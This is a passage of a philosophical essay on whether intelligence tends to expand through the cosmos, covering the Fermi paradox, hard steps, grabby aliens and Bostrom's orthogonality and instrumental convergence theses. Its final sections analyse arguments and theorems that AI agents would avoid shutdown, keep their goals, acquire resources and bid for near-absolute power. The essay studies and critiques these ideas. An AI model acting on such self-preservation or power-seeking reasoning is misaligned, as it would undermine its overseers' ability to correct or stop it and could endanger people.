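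Expansion might also need little intelligence. Freitas's probe required only basic AI, and bacteria copy themselves without any understanding. A simple machine that could survive the journey and reproduce might fill a galaxy with copies of itself, and its descendants need not become more intelligent. Even if a superintelligence built the first one, the result could be a universe full of machines with very little intelligence.

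### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced civilisations will shrink rather than expand. In his transcension hypothesis, they move into ever smaller and denser systems until they live in something like a black hole. There, he suggests, they might meet every other civilisation that has done the same.

Smart distinguishes evolution, which is experimental and unpredictable, from development, which leads to predictable results. An embryo, for example, develops into an adult through a fixed series of stages. Smart thinks the universe develops too, and that the move inward is one of its stages. As evidence, he says that throughout history the most complex networks have always moved towards greater density and miniaturisation.

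Embryos develop predictably because selection has shaped their genes over many generations. To complete the comparison, Smart supposes that universes also reproduce and undergo selection, but nobody has observed this. He concedes that little science exists today to prove or disprove his beliefs.

Armstrong and Sandberg object that the hypothesis would also have to apply to every member of every civilisation, whatever their values and even if the civilisations had never been in contact. A single group of dissenters could start expanding. A civilisation that has turned inward is therefore stable only if it can prevent anyone from leaving.

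Vidal also calls black holes attractors for intelligence, but his version allows for growth. He measures civilisations by Kardashev's scale of energy use and by a scale from the cosmologist John Barrow, which ranks them by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects about a metre across down to the structure of spacetime at 10^(−35) metres. Vidal argues that a civilisation at the end of Barrow's scale could use black holes as power sources, as telescopes and, following Lloyd, as the ultimate computers.

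These possible uses are reasons to want a black hole, but they do not show that civilisations with different aims would all end up using one, or return to doing so after a disturbance. Vidal's civilisations would also still need fuel, and he suggests that some known X-ray binaries, in which a dense object pulls gas from a companion star, might be civilisations feeding on stars. Astronomers already explain these systems by natural processes. If Vidal is right, however, the inhabitants would eventually have to find another star, so turning inward could lead to expansion.

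### Making universes or waiting for the cold

Vidal thinks the most serious long-term problem for any civilisation is that the universe runs down. One solution he discusses is to make new universes, an idea he calls cosmological artificial selection. It builds on a proposal by the physicist Lee Smolin that black holes produce new universes whose physical constants differ slightly from those of the parent universe. Universes with more black holes would therefore produce more new universes. In Vidal's version, intelligent beings take over the process and choose the constants.

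In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Vidal calls a speculation scientific only if we have strong reasons to expect future observations to test it. Philosophical speculations extend scientific knowledge to answer fundamental questions. He classes artificial selection as philosophical, which seems right because nobody knows how to make a universe or detect one afterwards.

Making a universe might require very little space, so a civilisation could do it without leaving home. But if the makers could choose the new universe's physical constants and do nothing else to it, neither entering it nor sending anything in, they would still die with the old one. They would have as much reason as before to gather energy and postpone the end, unless they were content to leave descendants they could never meet.

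Sandberg, Armstrong and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might be asleep. They called this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature, and the background radiation cools as the universe expands. A joule could erase twice as many bits at 1.5 kelvin as at 3 kelvin. If dark energy stays constant, the temperature will approach a minimum of about 10^(−30) kelvin after more than a trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could now, and its silence in the meantime would help explain why we see no aliens.

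Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a rebuttal in 2019. They pointed out that a computer can transfer its entropy to any system that is still sufficiently ordered, not only to the background radiation. For example, it can swap an unwanted bit for a zero in a blank memory, in principle without using any energy, so a memory of a million zeros can take in a million unwanted bits. This capacity is the same at 3 kelvin as at 10^(−30) kelvin, so waiting gains nothing. The universe today contains vast resources that can serve the same purpose, so the promised gain of 10^30 disappears.

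Even if aestivation were worthwhile, a civilisation would still have reason to expand first. Galaxies are moving out of reach and stars are burning their fuel, so it would do best to collect its resources before sleeping, and it would also have to guard them. We could mistake its quiet for a lack of interest in space when it had already occupied everything nearby.

Only Smart's alternative directly contradicts expansion, and it requires all civilisations to agree. This gives expansion an advantage. If 99 civilisations in 100 stay at home and one spreads to a million galaxies, nearly every inhabited galaxy will belong to the one that expanded. But since most civilisations stayed at home, this wouldn't show that intelligence tends to expand, nor would it show that the colonies would survive and keep computing.

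### Kurzweil, Teilhard and the charge of religion

Teilhard rejected expansion through space long before Kurzweil made it the final epoch. The philosopher Steinhart (2008) compares the two in detail in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*. He wants transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, to take Teilhard seriously. He replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with computing power and finds a story very similar to Kurzweil's, in which matter organises itself, life and thought appear, and machines join minds into a layer around the Earth.

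Kurzweil and Teilhard imagine different endings. Kurzweil wants intelligence to convert "dumb" matter into computers. Teilhard mentions that people might move to Venus or contact another noosphere, but in Steinhart's reading he considers material expansion a dead end because matter is finite. For Teilhard, humanity leaves its material form at a critical point, the return of Christ. Steinhart translates this into software that runs on a physical level deeper than matter. His translation makes Teilhard easier for a programmer to accept, but nobody has found such a level or shown how a mind could move there.

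According to a 2017 essay in Cabinet, Teilhard divided history into six epochs that match Kurzweil's almost perfectly. Steinhart is more careful, acknowledging that he is fitting Teilhard's material into Kurzweil's six epochs and counting only four stages that Teilhard observed in the past. The two schemes do resemble each other, but the matching number of epochs comes partly from how people have compared them.

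Some critics conclude that belief in the singularity is a secular form of religion. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, the theologian DeLashmutt finds a "techno-theological eschatology", a technological doctrine of last things, in Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler. He argues that all three give information technology ultimate significance. Like followers of some religions, believers in the singularity expect a great transformation, an escape from death and, in some versions, the resurrection of the dead. Kurzweil has said that he hopes to bring back his father, and he has written that evolution moves towards our idea of God without ever reaching it.

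A defender can answer that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis. The discovery of background radiation in the 1960s persuaded most of them that the universe did have a hot, dense beginning.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's sixth epoch. If people have hoped for the same ending for centuries, they may accept a new version too easily, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the hope. Astronomers could check the consequences of Lemaître's theory. Kurzweil's dated forecasts can also be proven wrong, but the prediction that "the universe will wake up" has no deadline.

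Steinhart returned to this problem in *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind* (2012). He compares Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns with Barrow and Tipler's Final Anthropic Principle, since each is supposed to ensure that intelligence keeps rising. If the singularity doesn't arrive as predicted, he says, sceptics may dismiss these laws as pseudo-science, but believers could reply that the law works across a series of universes and that ours is too primitive to reach the last epoch. Lemaître's defenders never needed such a reply, and anyone who adopts it can no longer use Kurzweil's law to predict what will happen in this universe.

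## Whether many paths lead to intelligence

Teilhard and Kurzweil both treat a long rise in the past as a law. To be an attractor, intelligence would have to emerge from histories that begin differently, but we know of only one history that produced a technological species. Researchers have tried to learn more from that history by ranking very different systems on one scale and by looking for abilities that evolved more than once. They have also searched the sky for other technological species.

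### Energy through each gram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, makes the widest comparison. He ranks everything from galaxies to laptops by energy rate density, the energy that flows each second through each gram, and takes this as a measure of complexity. In watts per kilogram, his values are:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
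| Sun today | 0.0002 |
| Most energy-intensive plants | about 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Farming society, 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| World society today | 50 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 200 |

The figures for societies rise because each person uses more energy. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, estimates that an australopithecine, an early relative of humans, used 0.1 kilowatts, while a person in a developed country today uses 12.5 kilowatts.

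The order matches most people's sense of what is complex, but Chaisson chose the measure partly for that reason. He rejects total energy because a star has more of it than an amoeba, although the amoeba is surely more complicated. The ranking also depends on other choices, such as counting only the mass of the people in a society. Adding one tonne of buildings and machines per person would lower today's world average from 50 to about 2.4, close to the value for a human body. A candle flame, which he doesn't list, would rank far above a brain.

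The measure is a poor guide to intelligence. Mouse brains score about 10, not far below human brains, and birds' bodies score higher than ours. Chaisson says it measures complexity, "not necessarily" intelligence.

He also doubts that the rise is heading for a final state. He uses "singularity" for any major milestone in evolution, including the origin of life and the beginning of language. He thinks a technological singularity may be near, but that it would be one of many and is unlikely to be the culmination of cosmic evolution. He sees no goal in the process, though he admits he can't prove there is none. His data fit this view, since energy rate density often rises steeply in one type of system and then levels off, while a newer type overtakes it.

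### Accident, spread and convergence

Several founders of modern evolutionary theory thought that human-like intelligence was a rare accident. Tipler traces the argument back to Alfred Russel Wallace and summarises how George Gaylord Simpson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr later defended it. The argument is that natural selection favours what helps an animal during its own life, so it could not have favoured the first chordates (the group that includes all vertebrates) on the grounds that their descendants might think half a billion years later. Evolution can take an enormous number of paths, and few of them lead to intelligence.

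Mayr contrasted intelligence with eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 separate times and so cannot be very improbable. In 1995 he estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth and that only one had built a civilisation. But those species were not independent attempts, because most had close relatives with the same limitations and the first species to succeed could stop others from following.

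By Tipler's account, Francisco Ayala estimated that a planet with single-celled life has a chance below 10^(−1,000,000) of producing an intelligent species. Such a figure seems hard to justify without knowing how many evolutionary paths lead to intelligence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet every shuffle produces some order. Similarly, the odds against our own path could be as extreme as Ayala's figure even if many other paths also led to intelligence.

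The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how complexity could rise even if nothing favours it. Life began close to the lowest complexity that a living thing can have, so it had room to spread in only one direction. Suppose that 1,600 lineages start at level 1, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up one level and half move down, except that those already at level 1 stay there instead of moving down. After four steps the numbers are:

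| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages | 600 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

The highest level has risen from 1 to 5 and the average has more than doubled, but the largest group is still at the bottom, as bacteria are on Earth. This process would produce Teilhard's series from cells to large brains without his law of complexity. Complexity would also not be an attractor, because nothing would make a lineage complex again after it had become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their ancestors' gut and thrive without it.

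Biologists can test Gould's explanation by checking whether lineages well above the minimum complexity become more complex more often than they become simpler. The results so far seem to vary from trait to trait.

Simon Conway Morris, whose work on early animal fossils Gould had used, came to the opposite conclusion. He emphasised convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Crows make tools, octopuses solve puzzles, and dolphins learn from one another. The ancestors of crows separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm.

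This is good evidence that many paths lead to some forms of cognition. But all these animals inherited nerve cells, so they don't show how often life produces animals with nerve cells. On Earth that took more than three billion years.

The evidence for convergence on technology is much weaker. Dolphins have no hands and cannot light fires under water. Most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little chance to pass on what they learn. Some crows shape hooked tools, but nobody has seen them build on earlier designs far enough to develop anything like an industry. Neanderthals made fire and complex tools, but they inherited many of their abilities from a recent ancestor they shared with us.

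Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have taken over the niche that another technological species would have needed. They add that an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no traces we could recognise. Either suggestion could explain why we might see only one technological species even if technology evolves easily, but neither gives us a second example.

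Humans have taken some of the later steps more than once. Farming began independently in several regions, and writing in both Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica. Once a species can speak, teach and use its hands, many paths may lead to cities. But all these examples come from one species, so they are not evidence of how often such a species appears.

### Why rare successes come late

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate how rare intelligence is from the date when we appeared. The Earth took roughly 5 billion years to produce us, and the Sun's main stage lasts about 10 billion. The two periods are similar, although evolution and the burning of hydrogen seem to have nothing to do with each other. Carter considered how long evolution would typically need to produce observers:

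- If it needed much less time than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- If it needed about the same time, the match would be an unlikely coincidence.
- If it needed far more time, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would usually do so late.

Carter preferred the last explanation. He proposed that evolution had to pass through a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

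Suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and intelligence requires four steps in a fixed order, each taking 50 billion years on average. Any one step has about a 10 per cent chance of happening in time. If the order didn't matter, the chance of all four happening in time would be about 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. Only one of the 24 possible orders is right, so intelligence arises on about four such planets in a million.

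The chance of success grows as the fourth power of the time available. In half the time it is only a sixteenth as large, so most of the successful planets finish late. The same calculation for other numbers of steps gives:

| Hard steps | Successes in first half | Successes in last fifth | Average time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 6% | 59% | 1.0 |
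| 6 | 2% | 74% | 0.7 |

On the successful planets, the steps are also evenly spaced on average. Each step is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so the four dates are like random marks on a line, dividing 5 billion years into five gaps that average a billion years each. Making one step ten times harder reduces the number of successful planets to about a tenth but hardly changes the spacing.

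Carter thought the Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. In more recent models, complex life has 1 to 1.9 billion years left, which fits more steps. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), for example, assumes four. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of about three, as the hard-steps model predicts.

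Mills and colleagues doubt that these steps were hard. They offer other explanations for why each step seems to have happened only once and why we appeared so late, but they don't claim to have disproved Carter's model.

An evolutionary step may look unique because the evidence of other instances has disappeared. Biologists long believed that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into the structures that carry out photosynthesis only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. We know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the step had happened twice.

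The first success can also prevent others. The first microbes to release oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals developing the same ability. By filling the air with oxygen, they also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Oxygen might explain the delay as well. People need 53 to 59 per cent of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been suitable for us for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Once there was enough oxygen, people evolved fairly quickly.

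This makes a biological hard step less necessary, but Carter could ask the same question about oxygen. If oxygen usually builds up much faster than stars age, we should still expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually builds up much more slowly, the build-up is itself a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that a geological version of the model could survive, and that nobody knows whether the Earth developed at a typical speed. Telescopes may eventually help to test this, because oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps.

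### The argument from silence

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. Michael Hart in 1975 and Tipler in 1980 turned the question into an argument that there are none nearby. Tipler calculated that self-copying probes with present-day rockets could reach every star system in the Galaxy within 100 million years. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a civilisation that arose even slightly earlier than ours would have had enough time. One civilisation would need to launch only once, yet we see no probes here.

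Supposing that civilisations usually destroy themselves or prefer to stay at home would not help much, because such an explanation has to apply to almost all of them.

The lack of radio signals is weaker evidence than the lack of visitors. In 2018, Jason Wright, one of Mills's co-authors, and two colleagues calculated what fraction of the possible range of signals astronomers had searched. It was about the same as the volume of a large hot tub compared with that of the Earth's oceans.

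*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the lack of any sign of alien civilizations seems surprising only because people underestimate their uncertainty. The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate how many such civilizations exist, multiplies factors such as the number of habitable planets and the fraction of them that develop life. People tend to use a single best guess for each factor.

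Their simplified example shows why this misleads. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10^(−44). But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of it. In half of the draws, the expected number is below nine.

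Sandberg and colleagues argue that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. Even when they only recombined other researchers' published guesses, they found a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With their own estimates, the chances rose to 52 and 38 per cent, according to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026).

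That paper recalculates the chances as 48 and 26 per cent. It then uses the fact that humanity exists to rule out the most pessimistic values, which reduces the chances to 32 and 2.4 per cent. This last step is open to question, because our existence may be weak evidence of how many others are within sight. If the whole universe is much larger than the part we can see, observers would exist somewhere even if life were extraordinarily rare, and each group would find itself alone.

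### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson asks why we seem to have appeared so early in the history of the universe. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing it. Most civilisations should therefore arise around small stars in the distant future.

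Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, suggest that there is a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds it empty must have appeared early. The model has three inputs:

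| Input | How they estimate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time | hard steps in the Earth's history | sixth power, plausibly third to twelfth |
| How often grabby civilisations begin | assumption that our date is typical for their origins | about one per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | no alien regions visible in our sky | more than half the speed of light |

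The speed estimate is based on how long we could see an expanding civilisation before it reached us. Ignoring the expansion of space, suppose a civilisation starts a billion light-years away. Its first light reaches us after a billion years. If it expands at a tenth of light speed, it arrives nine billion years after that light, so we would very probably see it. At three-quarters of light speed, it arrives only about 330 million years after its light. Most observers would see nothing, and those close enough to see it would soon be inside its territory.

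Given these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet such a civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

These results depend heavily on the hard steps. If Mills and colleagues are right and there were none, we may not have arrived early enough to need a deadline to explain it. In the earlier model from *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), which doesn't use the hard-steps rule, humanity arrives only slightly before the average if nobody expands. Planets around small stars may also be poor places for life, for example because of flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life must follow a path like the Earth's.

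The model cannot show that civilisations tend to expand and last, because grabby civilisations are by definition the ones that do. It also provides very little evidence about their intelligence, since expansion may not require much.

Astronomers have looked for expansion on this scale. A civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, which would make the galaxy unusually bright in the infrared. The G-HAT survey looked for this in NASA's WISE satellite data on about 100,000 galaxies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that the survey found no obvious case. About 50 galaxies were bright enough to deserve a closer look, but dust warmed by young stars can also make a galaxy bright in the infrared.

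A 2024 search for similar structures around individual stars in our Galaxy found seven candidates among five million. Other astronomers soon argued that the heat from at least three of them probably came from distant, dusty galaxies behind the stars.

The infrared results are evidence against galaxies full of civilisations that use most of the starlight. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that civilisations could expand without using much energy, which these surveys would miss. The survey of galaxies also doesn't rule out Hanson's model, which predicts that most observers will see no other civilisations.

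### Rare entry and a strong pull

The absence of any sign of other civilisations limits how many can have expanded, which depends on how many arise and how likely each is to expand. Suppose no civilisation has expanded in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If one star in a million produces a civilisation, 100,000 have arisen there without expanding, which is strong evidence that civilisations do not tend to expand. If only one star in a trillion produces one, the galaxy has probably never had a civilisation, so the lack of expansion there isn't evidence about what civilisations do.

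Hanson and colleagues also find that civilisations can be common only if very few of them expand. With their middle value for the hard steps, we should expect another civilisation to have existed at some time in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby.

A saturated cosmos could therefore be an attractor for technological civilisations even if few planets ever produce such a civilisation. Because civilisations could spread, one might be enough to fill a region of millions of galaxies. But if the chance of one arising on any given planet is low enough, most regions of that size will never have one, and any region that does fill with intelligence will do so by luck.

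Tipler believes both that evolution is extremely unlikely to produce intelligence and that physics guarantees it. He reconciles the two by saying that a "random" mutation is one that people cannot predict, even though earlier conditions fully determine it. If the laws of physics require life at the end of time, as he argues from unitarity, then the right mutations had to occur. He also argues that intelligence must be rare, because expanding species consume matter, and too many of them would use it up and die out before the end.

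This is consistent, since an event can look improbable to someone who knows only part of its causes. But Tipler can't use Ayala's figure to estimate how many intelligent species exist while also holding that physics overrides it. He allows at most 10^28 planets of at least the Earth's mass in the visible universe. With odds of 10^(−1,000,000) for each, the expected number of intelligent species is practically zero, but he needs about one in every region 10 billion light-years across. His case for their existence therefore rests entirely on his argument from physics, which no biological evidence supports.

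## Whether intelligence supplies its own direction

A single civilisation could fill millions of galaxies, but only if it wanted to. If the sufficiency claim is true, growing intelligence provides that motive by itself, whereas Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it doesn't.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent, however clever or stupid, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it wants for its own sake. He imagines a graph of all possible agents, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition.

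He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that the combinations are possible, not that engineers could easily build them.

### An agent with one small task

A superintelligence that wants only to make 32 paperclips and then stop is not a contradiction. It would be extremely good at making paperclips but would have no reason to make a 33rd. If such an agent is possible, intelligence alone is not enough to saturate the cosmos.

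Whether it would stop depends on its exact goal. Bostrom points out that an agent whose only goal is "make 32 paperclips" can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may use spare resources to check repeatedly. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000 and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, the third by 0.000009 and the fourth by 0.0000009. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking for ever and may keep acquiring resources to do so. If each check subtracts a millionth of the value of the finished job, the agent stops after three.

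The goal therefore has to include a wish to stop or some penalty for carrying on. A deadline can have the same effect. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind first would only delay the milk.

### Whether clever minds would agree on values

The sufficiency claim could still be true if all sufficiently intelligent minds came to want the same things. Moral realists, who think moral facts exist whatever anyone believes, can argue that such minds would, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these facts and understanding them would make it act on them.

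David Hume rejected the last premise because he thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might lack some faculty needed to grasp morality. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning.

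Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers the skills that expansion requires but leaves out moral insight, so a realist can complain that he wins by definition. To refute him, the realist would have to show that nobody can be a superb engineer without also being good, and the existence of clever, callous people suggests otherwise.

Today's language models learn about engineering and morality from the same texts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that systems trained on human writing pick up moral understanding along with other abilities. But a conversation doesn't show how a system would act with power,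 and this understanding comes from human writing, not from intelligence as such.

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, offers a different route to good values in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He expects superintelligence to come from people who edit their own genes and use AI as a tool. What he calls a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would understand how life feels to other creatures as well as how to solve problems. He thinks such a mind could not remain indifferent to agony once it knew what agony was like.

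Pain mainly motivates whoever feels it to end their own pain, so a mind that shared everyone's suffering could cut the connection instead of helping. Pearce also hopes that redesigned people will lack the molecular machinery for unpleasant experience, and then it's hard to see how they would know what agony feels like. His argument doesn't extend to digital computers, which he calls "zombies" because he thinks they experience nothing, so he gives no reason to expect good values from them.

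Tipler (2012) makes the boldest claim, arguing in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* that science and rationality contain an ethical system that would prevent AIs from destroying humanity even if they wished to. The most plausible form of this idea comes from Jacob Bronowski, who argued in the 1950s that scientists can find the truth only if they report honestly and tolerate dissent. Those rules apply to anyone who wants knowledge and depends on colleagues. But a machine that runs all its own experiments may not need colleagues, and a rule against faking data doesn't forbid destroying humanity.

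Even if all intelligent minds agreed on the right values, those values might not favour expansion. A utilitarian might want to fill the galaxies with happy lives, but many traditions associate wisdom with wanting less. Bostrom includes giving up material acquisitiveness among the values that people connect with wisdom, and superintelligences that converged on that value might not expand into space.

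### Means that serve many ends

Agents with different final goals might still expand if they all needed the same means. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain basic drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It states that some intermediate goals would help an agent to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

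- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- improving one's own reasoning
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

The last of these leads most directly to a saturated cosmos. An agent that can build a self-copying probe can obtain much of the reachable universe with roughly the resources needed for one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet or calculate better ways of running it.

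Bostrom considers whether impatience would make an agent stop expanding. Suppose the agent discounts the future exponentially. The speed of light keeps its territory from growing exponentially, so gains in the far future are worth almost nothing to it now. But the resources needed to launch a probe 100 million years from now also matter almost nothing to it now. When that time comes, the agent will compare those resources directly with the gain and may still find the launch worthwhile.

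He allows exceptions. A civilisation that starts late may find that others have taken everything, and an agent with reliable advisers may not want to spend resources on increasing its own intelligence.

Philosophers also dispute whether rational agents would protect their final goals. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent that abandons its goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent that wants paperclips and can predict the effects of abandoning that goal will expect fewer paperclips, and so has a reason to keep it.

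Gallow's analysis supports a modest tendency of this kind. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change its desires and be certain to choose a. Two of the three possible outcomes require it to keep its desires. If we know nothing about how much it wants each outcome, there is a 2/3 chance that its favourite is one of those two.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

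In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to prove that power is useful for most goals. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. An agent moves between these states, always following a policy that collects the most reward in the long run. They define a state's power as the reward an agent could obtain from there on, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

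For example, suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in one state for ever, so its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either can take the better one, which raises the average to 2/3. With 99 such states to choose from, the average is 0.99.

Turner and colleagues then ask how often an agent would choose to keep its options open. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. For example, if there are three permanent destinations, one of which is shutdown, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown receives the 3 in two of them, and the agent avoids it in the other four. With 1,000 destinations and 1,000 different rewards, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99.9 per cent of the assignments.

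These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent behaves optimally in a finite world it can observe completely and that the world's states have a suitable symmetry. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result about power to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. Counting every assignment of rewards equally also ignores designers' efforts to choose good ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

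Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a more general version that doesn't need rewards at each step. He considers an agent with random preferences over final outcomes and asks which of two positions it would choose:

| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every option the other position has, and more | more than half the time |
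| More control over outcomes in every direction | almost always |
| A larger range of options, but different ones | at least half the time |

He also shows that many real choices fit none of these rows, because gaining one option usually means losing another. We can't predict what an agent will do in such cases without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney thinks the tendency is more useful for prediction when an agent can gain nearly absolute power. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of getting its favourite outcome and otherwise gets its least favourite. If a successful bid for power would raise that chance to 99 per cent, and a failed bid would bring its least favourite outcome, the bid is worth making as long as the chance of failure is below 39 per cent. If success would raise the chance only to 61 per cent, the agent should not accept even a 2 per cent risk of failure.

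### Why the tendency may be weak

Gallow also starts from random desires but reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom. His agents differ from those of Turner and colleagues mainly because they can care about everything that happens, including how they reach an outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for instance, might dislike interrupting its work to conquer the Earth. For any two plans, a random agent is then equally likely to prefer either one.

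When there are more than two options, he finds only three biases. Random agents tend to keep their desires, to prefer plans that leave less to chance, and to make choices that lead to further choices. None of these is the same as a bias towards survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between ending a game safely and playing Russian roulette, with the same choice again each time it survives. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so a random agent is more likely to play.

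Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. A defender of Bostrom can reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth much more easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the drawbacks are small without knowing the agent's desires. This seems too strong when the drawback is using physical resources. If a probe uses a billionth of an agent's energy, it will hardly affect most things the agent might want to do with energy.

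Thorstad objects that most agents have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that many agents want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it, and he finds no argument that shows this.

He also challenges the method of counting states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that most sets of rewards favour going there. If that is right, we have an easy way to contain dangerous machines. But an intelligent agent might regard all those states as much the same, in which case their number is little help in predicting what it will do. Likewise,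 a huge number of places to visit in the universe gives an agent a reason to leave home only if it cares about the differences between them.

Some writers think power-seeking doesn't depend on what agents are like. Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that if we picked a random plan that would achieve something extremely ambitious, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that power-seeking does depend on the agent, because real systems don't pick plans at random, and which plans they consider and reject depends on how people have built and trained them.

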